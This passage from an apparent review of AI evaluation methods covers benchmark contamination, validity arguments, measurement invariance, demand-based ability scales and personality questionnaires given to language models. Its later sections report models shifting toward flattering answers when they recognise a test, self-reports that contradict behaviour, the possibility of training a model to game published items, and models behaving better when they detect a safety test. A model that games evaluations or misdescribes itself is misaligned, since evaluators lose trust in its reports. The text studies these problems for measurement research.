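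People may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a doctor, so the benchmarks needn't match the visits exactly. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide no evidence about the neglected topics, not that models do worse on them. They want every health benchmark to come with a profile of its questions, just as reports of clinical trials describe the participants. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves a benchmark's items for each part of a skill, so users can look for such gaps themselves.

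### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the items private. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Privacy doesn't stop developers from training on similar items, and it prevents outsiders from finding flawed ones. Researchers who publish their items can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody has copied the items without it.

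Evaluators can also write new items, or change the names and numbers in old ones, and see whether the score falls. If a model has memorised a share m of the old items and would solve a share p of items without memorisation, the expected fall is m(1 − p). That is 10 points for the model in the earlier example, which had memorised a quarter of the items. Models have done significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues regard the drop as a likely sign of contamination.

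But the score would also fall if the new questions were harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to models trained before the old set was published. The evaluator also needs plenty of new items. With 500 old items and 100 new ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a fall of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Altered copies detect only memorised answers, so a model that has learned a set procedure for one type of question will still answer all the altered copies correctly.

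Audits can find scoring errors, but they can also miss them. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each problem, and they missed at least 82 flawed ones. Auditors should also check the problems that models pass. If they remove only the flawed problems that models fail, scores go up, and the test keeps problems that models pass because of memorization or weak tests of their answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, as they did in their experiment. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is expensive for the evaluator and may not offset training on data that only one developer has.

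A score free of all these problems can still be used to support a claim that is too broad. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore want a separate argument for each claim, and use GPQA, the multiple-choice science benchmark, as an example. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support it, evaluators need to show that the questions cover these subjects well and that the results hold in other settings. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, they also need to show that GPQA scores predict results on other tests, such as graduate examinations. To claim that it can reason, they also have to separate reasoning from specialised knowledge and memorisation.

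The same approach works for SWE-bench Verified. A score of 80.9% supports the claim that a model's fixes pass the tests on about four fifths of 500 published problems. Showing that the model can do a software engineer's job would take much more evidence.

A written argument shows which evidence is missing but doesn't supply it. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the evidence subjective. They also point out that AI evaluation has no explicit theory of how its constructs relate to each other and to test scores. Cronbach and Meehl relied on such a theory in their work on anxiety.

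### When practice builds the skill

Training towards a test can be acceptable. A learner who practises parking for the driving test can park afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because developers are supposed to close the gap between predicting text and doing useful work. If customers want a model that repairs software, training it on a great many repairs seems right. Salaudeen and colleagues note that technical changes that raise scores on several benchmarks have also tended to help on new tasks.

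Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this question for GSM8K. The extra training erased the newer models' lead, but the older models may have learned some mathematics from the 600,000 problems, in which case the newer models really had been better at mathematics.

Evaluators can separate gains in skill from familiarity with the test by testing the same model before and after the training, both on the benchmark and on tasks that are less and less like it. Suppose the model's benchmark score rises by 20 points, its score on fresh items of the same kind by 15, and its score on the same skill in a different format by 6. If the three tests are about equally hard, roughly 5 of the 20 points come from familiarity with the items, 9 from familiarity with the format, and 6 from a skill the model can use elsewhere.

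The more distant tasks need to be chosen carefully. Each group of tasks in *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same business. Each training task involves some of that business's rules, and the test tasks combine these rules in new ways. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, a model could improve by copying a template. A model could also learn from the training tasks without improving on the test if the two had nothing in common.

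For MMLU, the results on ARC and HellaSwag suggest that much of the newer models' lead came from familiarity with the format. For coding, evaluators could send a model's fixes for newly reported bugs to the software's maintainers instead of relying on hidden tests, and see whether the maintainers accept more fixes after the training than before.

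## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a model

Developers often give a model an exam written for people and report where it would rank among the candidates. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with the SAT, the GRE and the LSAT, an admissions test for law schools. Even if a model has never seen the questions, it may have more or less of the ability the exam is meant to measure than a person with the same score.

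The problem is older than AI. For example, long word problems in a mathematics test put poor readers at a disadvantage. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, regardless of their group.

### The same score from different abilities

Psychometricians often check for invariance with a linear model:

x = ν + λη + ε

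Here x is the score and η (eta) is the test-taker's level on the construct. The loading, λ, is how many points each additional unit of the construct adds to the score. The intercept, ν (nu), is the expected score of a test-taker whose level is zero, and ε is random error.

Suppose a mathematics exam works as follows in the two groups, leaving out the error:

- people: x = 20 + 10η
- models: x = 40 + 10η

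Suppose a person and a model both score 60 on an exam, but the person's ability is 4 and the model's is 2. Twenty of the model's points might come from long practice with the exam's format.

The loadings in this example are equal, so ten more points mean one more unit of ability in both groups. An evaluator can therefore compare the score gap between two models with the gap between two students. To say that a model is as able as a student with the same score, the evaluator also needs equal intercepts. If the equation for models were x = 50 + 5η, even the gaps would not be comparable, because going from 60 to 70 would take two units of ability in a model and one in a person.

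Because η is a latent variable, researchers test for invariance with many items and many test-takers. They fit the equations to both groups' answers, first letting the parameters differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. If forcing a set of parameters to be equal makes the fit clearly worse, the groups differ in those parameters.

This check can detect only uneven advantages. If models gained extra points on every item in proportion to its loading, their answers would look exactly like those of more able test-takers. A test can therefore pass the check and still overrate every model.

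### Questions that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a lack of invariance in a single item, meaning that a person and a model of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. In the IRT formula, the item has one difficulty for people and another for models.

Suppose questions about obscure chemicals have a difficulty of 1 for people and −1 for models, visual puzzles have a difficulty of −1 for people and 1 for models, and every question has a discrimination of 1. A person with an ability of 0 then gets 27% of the chemistry questions and 73% of the puzzles right, while a model with the same ability gets 73% of the chemistry questions and 27% of the puzzles right. The person and the model both score 50% on a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question. If four fifths of the questions are about chemistry, the model scores 64% and the person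 36%.

Developers of human tests look for DIF by comparing members of the two groups who have the same total score. If one group does worse on an item, the developers can rewrite or drop it. This works when most items are fair to both groups. In the example, half the items favour people and half favour models, so total scores can't fairly match people with models, and the answers alone don't show which half is biased.

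### The case for tests designed for AI

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's score on a human test doesn't count as a measurement of the human trait until someone has shown that the test works the same way in models. Test developers calibrate a human test on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models. The items may relate to the trait differently in models, or models may not have the trait at all.

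In the worked example, an item from a personality questionnaire had a loading of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. The evidence cited on ability tests comes from other researchers. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, found that language models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, though how common it is should be irrelevant to the skills most tests are meant to measure.

Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If fine-tuning raises one model's accuracy on law by 20 points, its total score rises by about 2.5 points. The same improvement in another model's chemistry accuracy adds 0.4. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call the law model more generally intelligent for that reason.

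Another concern is how people will use the scores. A test made for people can leave out things that nearly all its candidates can do, but a model may be unable to do them. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Examiners presumably don't test whether candidates invent precedents, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do.

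Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find the dimensions on which models differ, some of which may have no human counterpart, and to build and validate tests for them from scratch. They consider a test valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. AI researchers are well placed to check the causal part because they can change a model's training data or prompt and see whether the score changes as the theory predicts.

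The work could take a long time. Sühr and colleagues give working memory as their example of a well-established construct. Psychologists proposed it in 1974 and were still distinguishing it from short-term memory in 1999. Companies release new models every few months, and Sühr and colleagues list this pace among the unsolved problems.

Their argument is also narrower than their title suggests. An evaluator needs invariance to claim that a model reasons as well as a lawyer, but not to claim only that it can answer bar exam questions, because that claim is about the questions. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on human tests can be informative, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, since rankings have often stayed the same when researchers rebuilt a test with new items. But they point out that this stability depends on the models having the same training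 data. A model's lead over people on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

### Human abilities as a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human abilities are organised, which combines Carroll's three layers with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The test covers ten abilities derived from the theory, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

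Tests of educated adults are a natural place to start if the question is whether an AI can do what an educated adult can. A list of abilities that psychologists worked out over decades is also less arbitrary than a set of popular benchmarks. Scoring each ability on the list reveals gaps that an average over benchmarks would hide, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

The definition can serve as a checklist even if the ten abilities are not separate factors in models, and Ilić and Gignac could not separate even four of the theory's broad abilities. The percentage is harder to defend, because a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next but is perfect at everything else would score 90%, the same as one that falls slightly short on every ability. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and other weights would put models at different distances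 from 100%.

The list may also be missing some abilities. The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival method, argues that factor analysis cannot find an ability that nearly all test-takers share, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. The team makes this point about AI models, but it applies to people as well. A theory built on differences between adults could easily leave out something that every healthy adult can do, and a model could then score 100% without being able to do it.

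### People and models on four axes

In 2026, researchers tried to put people on the same scale as models. They started from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

A single scale could not fit the data. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and are close to guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. Whichever group the scale ranks higher, it will be wrong about one of these benchmarks. The one-scale version therefore leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This improves the fit but removes the tests on which people have the advantage.

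They then gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four loadings:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

In the formula, d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds up the abilities, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit never converged.

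The four-axis model was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out by itself), and legacy question answering (older benchmarks).

But the data alone did not determine these axes. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to be better than their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The best models ranked higher than average adults in fluid intelligence in six runs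 and lower in the other four.

The science axis is the clearest warning that a test made for people may measure something different in a model. Every model since 2023 scores higher on it than every group of people, including the committees of experts. On one multiple-choice chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers conclude that scores on these benchmarks depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science.

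Adding axes also doesn't establish invariance. The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one set of loadings for both people and models, so it assumes that the benchmark works the same way in both. If people do well on puzzles and models do well on chemistry, the analysis treats the difference as two abilities. With so few scores, it can't distinguish two real abilities from two tests that each favour one group.

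### Rating the questions instead of comparing test-takers

All of these methods infer abilities by comparing test-takers with one another, whereas ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts from the questions. Zhou and colleagues first described it in the 2025 preprint of *General Scales* and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026.

The method uses 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, formal, applied and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three examples of each. For example, a puzzle might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Zhou and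 colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o used the 18 rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings. Each question also has a nineteenth score for how hard its answer is to guess.

A benchmark's demand profile combines the ratings of all its questions and shows what a model needs to do well. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions don't cover a range of levels in the ability it is supposed to measure, and lacks specificity if they also vary in other demands. The civil service exam in their collection is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. The ADeLe Team later used these criteria to compare what 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with what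 they do measure. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. These results are harsh and depend on the team's cut-offs. A benchmark whose questions all require the same amount of reasoning would fail on sensitivity, even though a model without that much reasoning ability would do badly on it.

### From demands to abilities

Zhou and colleagues build a model's ability profile by running the model on all the questions and analyzing the results one rubric at a time. For natural science at level 4, for example, they keep only the questions rated 4 in natural science and no higher than 4 in anything else. They calculate the share the model gets right, repeat this for each level, and fit an S-shaped curve through the results. The model's ability on that rubric is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

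Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method, and it gets 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions right. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. Burden wanted a capability to stay the same in this way when the mix of questions changes. Other models' results don't affect the ability either, whereas an IRT estimate can change whenever evaluators add new models to the calibration.

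Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA family and a family of small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at modelling other minds, though that result rests on only about 300 questions.

A physics score combines quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science, which these levels measure separately. In our running example, a small reasoning model might be at level 5 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in natural science. It should then do well on physics problems that state the laws it needs, and badly on problems where it has to recall an obscure law.

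The profiles depend on the test more than the Llama example suggests. A question rated 4 in natural science can also be rated 4 in logic, so a model may fail it because it is weak in logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates therefore depend on which demands occur together in the questions they collected.

Estimates of high ability also depend heavily on an assumption. If a model still solves 80% of the questions at level 5, we know only that its ability is above 5. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half of the total weight when fitting the curve. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, got 84% of all the questions right, so its highest ability estimates depend partly on that assumption. Measuring newer models would require harder questions.

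### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model to estimate from a question's 19 ratings whether the model will get it right. They compared these predictors with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a simpler method based on the questions' vocabulary. The table gives each method's chance of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong (0.5 for guessing). The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

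| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Vocabulary of the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings help most on the least familiar questions. On new tasks, the success rates predicted from them differed from the actual rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings exist, training the predictor takes four seconds on a laptop, while the fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

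Predicting results on new tasks is a fairly mild test, because the predictor may have seen other tasks from the same benchmark. New benchmarks are closer to what a company faces when it puts a model to a new use, and results on them were weaker for reasoning models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The predictor is still better than an average score, which can't distinguish between questions, but 0.71 is too low to rely on for a single important answer.

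These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictor uses the ratings and not the profiles. They also don't show that the 18 rubrics are the right ones. Six of the 19 ratings predicted almost as well as all of them, and slightly better for o1 on new benchmarks (0.74). A predictor that used only unusualness, length and guessability, none of which is an ability, also did fairly well. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone builds a predictive model on top. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence for any particular list of abilities.

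### Human rubrics and an AI grader

The rubrics come largely from human psychology, including the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, with additions from research on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative about machines, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count both towards AGI. ADeLe doesn't require models' answers to follow the same statistical pattern as people's, so it avoids part of Sühr and colleagues' objection. But it still assumes that what makes a question demanding for a person also makes it demanding for a model.

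That assumption is part of how the levels are defined. A question is at level 3 if a random group of 10³ people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. If people succeed or fail independently, about 26% of them can answer a question at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The scale depends on people rather than on other AI models, so DIF can return in a new form. Zhou and colleagues note that models sometimes solve college-level mathematics problems and fail at basic arithmetic. The arithmetic question would get a low rating because people find it easy, and the prediction for the model would be too optimistic.

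In practice, GPT-4o estimates the levels. Five people rated a sample of the questions, agreed reasonably well with one another, and then settled on a joint rating. The average agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 0.86, which the preprint calls a correlation in one place and an index of agreement in another. The difference matters because the correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o rated every question exactly one level higher than the people did, and every model's ability would then come out one level too high.

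GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This probably isn't because it rated questions as demanding when they were hard for it, since its successes were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that don't use its ratings.

*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, applies 16 of the rubrics to choose small subsets of benchmarks, again with GPT-4o as the rater. This is not a replication. A replication would need different raters and benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues did not choose. The published version still covers only text. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for questions now rated 5 or more. The ADeLe Team has asked others to help build the next version because models have improved a great deal since the first.

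Researchers could also check the ratings without an AI grader, because each level is defined by the share of adults who can solve its questions. They could give the questions to a random sample of adults (several hundred would be enough) and see whether about a quarter solve those at level 1 and about 3% solve those at level 2. If people's results on a question match its rating but models of the right ability still fail it, the question would have differential item functioning (DIF).

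## Personality and attitude questionnaires given to AI models

Personality questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel comfortable around people", usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Unlike ability tests, they have no right answers. The score for a trait is the average of the answers to its statements. The best-known questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, openness to experience, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards stress and negative feelings). Attitude questionnaires work the same way, with statements about, for example, women or racial minorities.

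Psychologists call this method self-report. It relies on people knowing roughly how they usually behave and being willing to say so. Some people agree with almost any statement, and many describe themselves as better than they are. Even so, Big Five scores predict a good deal about how people behave and how their lives turn out.

Researchers hoped that questionnaires could reveal a model's propensities as quickly as they reveal a person's. Evaluators would otherwise have to read many of a model's conversations to find out whether it tends to be cautious, flattering or prejudiced. But unlike a person, a model can't draw on years of observing itself. It learned to write about personality from other people's text, and post-training may have changed how it describes itself without changing how it treats users.

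### Agreeing with opposite statements

Suppose a questionnaire measures extraversion with two items, "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", each answered from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Agreeing with the second item indicates low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6 before averaging the two. A very sociable person answers 5 and 1, which become 5 and 5, and scores 5. A program that answers 5 to everything scores 3, so it looks moderately sociable, like someone who answered 3 to both items. It would have scored 5 on the first item alone and 1 on the second alone, so its score depends entirely on how the items are worded.

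*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured this agreement bias by subtracting the average of the reversed items from the average of the others, which gives 0 for a consistent test-taker and 4 for the program. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. About one person in ten had a larger bias than GPT-4, but fewer than one in 200 had a bias as large as the other two models did.

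A questionnaire with equal numbers of items worded toward the trait and against it cancels the bias out. If eight of ten items are worded toward the trait, a bias of 1.5 raises the score by 0.45 points. The researchers also worry that if a model's extraversion depends this much on the wording of the questions, it probably doesn't carry over to anything outside the questionnaire.

### Consistent answers with the wrong structure

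In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave three models the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 12 items for each of the Big Five traits. The models gave nearly identical answers every time, which left too little variation to correlate the items, so the researchers had them answer as 100 different characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga daily. In people's answers, the items form five groups, one for each trait, but none of the three models' answers showed this grouping.

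The table shows reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha as in the key stage 2 tests, and how well two versions of the human structure fit the answers. A fit of 0.95 or more is acceptable.

| Test-taker | Alpha | Fit with one factor per trait | Fit with three sub-scales per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

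People's answers don't reach 0.95 either, and with one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit as well as theirs. Adding the sub-scales, which divide extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy, brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but makes the fit worse for GPT-4's answers.

Alpha does not detect this because it only measures whether the items for one trait correlate with each other. If all 12 extraversion items correlate at 0.5, alpha is (12 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 0.92, even if those items correlate just as strongly with the items for conscientiousness. In that case, the questionnaire would be measuring one thing, such as how likeable the character is, under two names.

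### Answers that shift towards the desirable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, starting a new conversation for each batch. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores on the four traits that people consider desirable rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person above 88% of the population.

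The researchers think that the models recognised a personality test and gave more flattering answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers to questions asked one at a time shifted about as much as its answers to questions in batches of five. This is better evidence than the batch results alone, because a model given many questions together might just be making its answers consistent with one another.

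Agreement bias explains at most part of the shift. When the researchers reworded every item to mean the opposite, the shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference. Larger and more recent models tended to shift more. The answers were reliable by the usual standard, with an alpha above 0.8 for every trait, but the scores depended heavily on how many questions the model saw at once.

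### Attitudes on paper and in practice

These faults might not matter much if the scores still predicted behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for sexism, racism and morality did so. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each topic, one item at a time, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks.

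Reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer in both orders for 86% of the sexism items, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 19%. Scores on different questionnaires correlated much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism.

To measure sexism in practice, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and counted the gender-stereotyped words. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods each model recommended to white and Black people moving to the same city on an index of income, unemployment and similar indicators. For morality, they asked each model for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who is doing poor work.

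The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were weak or negative for all three. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that behaved in more sexist or racist ways tended to score as less sexist or racist on the questionnaires. In people, by contrast, higher scores on the sexism questionnaire go with harsher judgements of female job applicants. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour for personality.

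Model size may explain the negative result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users grew from 0.86 in the smallest model to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 in the larger ones. A small model may have too little information about Chicago to vary its recommendations by race, and a large one is probably also better at giving acceptable answers to questions about race. Even if size is the explanation, someone who chose the model with the lowest racism score on the questionnaire would still tend to get one that steers Black users to poorer areas.

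The sexism result is weaker. The models' letter scores all lay between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping, so there was little difference between models to predict. The list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, also includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women therefore get a higher communal count because "her" is also the possessive form.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well that training works on blunt statements.

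### A questionnaire written for language models

All these questionnaires were designed for people, and models may not differ from one another in the ways people do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation.

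Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits, measured by 100 of the items. The same traits appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the data separately, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait. These results indicate that the questionnaire has excellent reliability.

He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 ordinary user requests. Three AI models rated all 2,500 replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

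| Trait | A high scorer describes itself as | Self-report and people's ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user, engaged | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | keeping to the request, withholding judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
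| Verbosity | adding preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Suppose someone guesses which of two models people will rate higher on a trait by picking the one that rates itself higher. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the guess is right about 53% of the time when the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings is 0.09, and about 63% of the time when it is 0.40.

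Noise in people's ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, and their ratings agreed most closely with the AI judges' ratings on it. Models clearly differ in how cautious they appear, but their self-descriptions don't reflect these differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

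Verbosity is the only trait with some agreement, but self-reported verbosity had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12). Results for single traits are imprecise because there were only 25 models, some of them closely related. For verbosity, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average over the five traits is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

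The question format may be part of the problem. Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and offered four ways to respond. These items ranked the models in an order unrelated to the ranking from agree-or-disagree items on the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). Contreras acknowledges that models may answer surveys differently from how they respond in conversation. Even if that is the explanation, the questionnaire would be no more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how models behave in conversation.

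Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the finding needs replication. If it holds up, a developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that it worked.

### The favourable studies

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, makes the strongest case for giving personality tests to models. Serapio-García and colleagues gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models under many different character descriptions. Jung and colleagues report that reliability and validity were high for 8 of the 18. Contreras's review reports that trait scores from the largest instruction-tuned models correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When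 Serapio-García's team told a model to take on a personality, its later writing changed as expected.

That last result does concern behaviour and shows that developers can steer a model's personality. But the instruction changed both the answers and the text. An actor told to play a shy character will act shy both in an interview and on stage, and neither performance shows whether the actor is shy. Jung and Contreras compared models without such an instruction, which is closer to what an evaluator faces with a new model.

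Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Psychometrics* that four older models mostly passed tests of convergent and predictive validity. The models answered 13 questions about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. In three of the models, answers about the same topic correlated, as convergent validity requires. LLaMA-2 fell short of this on one question about buying.

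Their evidence for predictive validity is that answers about usefulness and ease accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers about buying, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for 248 human shoppers. Predictive validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense requires an outcome outside the test, but the models made no purchases, and both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire.

Li and colleagues' method of collecting answers also encourages such correlations. To get varied responses, they gave the first question a random answer, then had the model answer the others one by one with all the earlier answers included in its input. After a 7 for "enjoyable", the model will naturally give high answers to similar questions. This shows that it can identify which questions belong together and predict what a satisfied customer would probably say. This ability might help a researcher test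 a draft survey before paying people to take it.

The AI models imitate people's answers imperfectly. Ease of use predicted people's intention to buy more strongly than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), but usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four AI models. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with the human results because all the relationships are positive.

### Which uses the evidence supports

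A questionnaire can record how a chatbot describes itself. In Contreras's study, these descriptions hardly changed between sets of runs, so a company could use them to check whether a new version, or a new instruction to be cheerful, has changed the bot's self-description. The company would have to keep the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of questions per prompt the same, because each can change the score.

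The evidence best supports using a questionnaire to describe the bot's manner towards customers when a developer has told the model to adopt a personality and wants a quick check that the instruction worked. Without such an instruction, verbosity is the only trait for which questionnaire scores show any sign of matching what people notice, and a developer can judge verbosity by reading a few replies.

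None of these studies supports using questionnaires to predict harmful actions. Guardedness is the closest of Contreras's traits to safety, and its correlation with people's ratings was slightly negative. His 20 requests were also ordinary, so the study provides no evidence about rare, serious acts such as sabotage. If buyers relied on the scores, a developer could train a model to give reassuring answers to the 100 published items without changing anything else about it.

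Questionnaires were attractive mainly because they are cheap, but rating a model's behaviour can also be cheap. Contreras paid his raters $2.50 a session, or about $380 for all 151 sessions.

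## What safety benchmarks measure, and models that recognise a test

Most safety benchmarks test a model's behaviour instead of asking it to describe itself. The evaluator sends the model a few hundred harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and counts the refusals. Other benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmless requests that only look dangerous (over-refusal), repeats common falsehoods, relies on stereotypes, or knows things that could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators often average these results into one "safety" score.

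An average of safety benchmark scores is hard to interpret unless the benchmarks measure something in common. Even a good benchmark will overstate a model's safety if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different constructs do (discriminant validity). Cronbach and Meehl used both to argue that a test measured proneness to anxiety.

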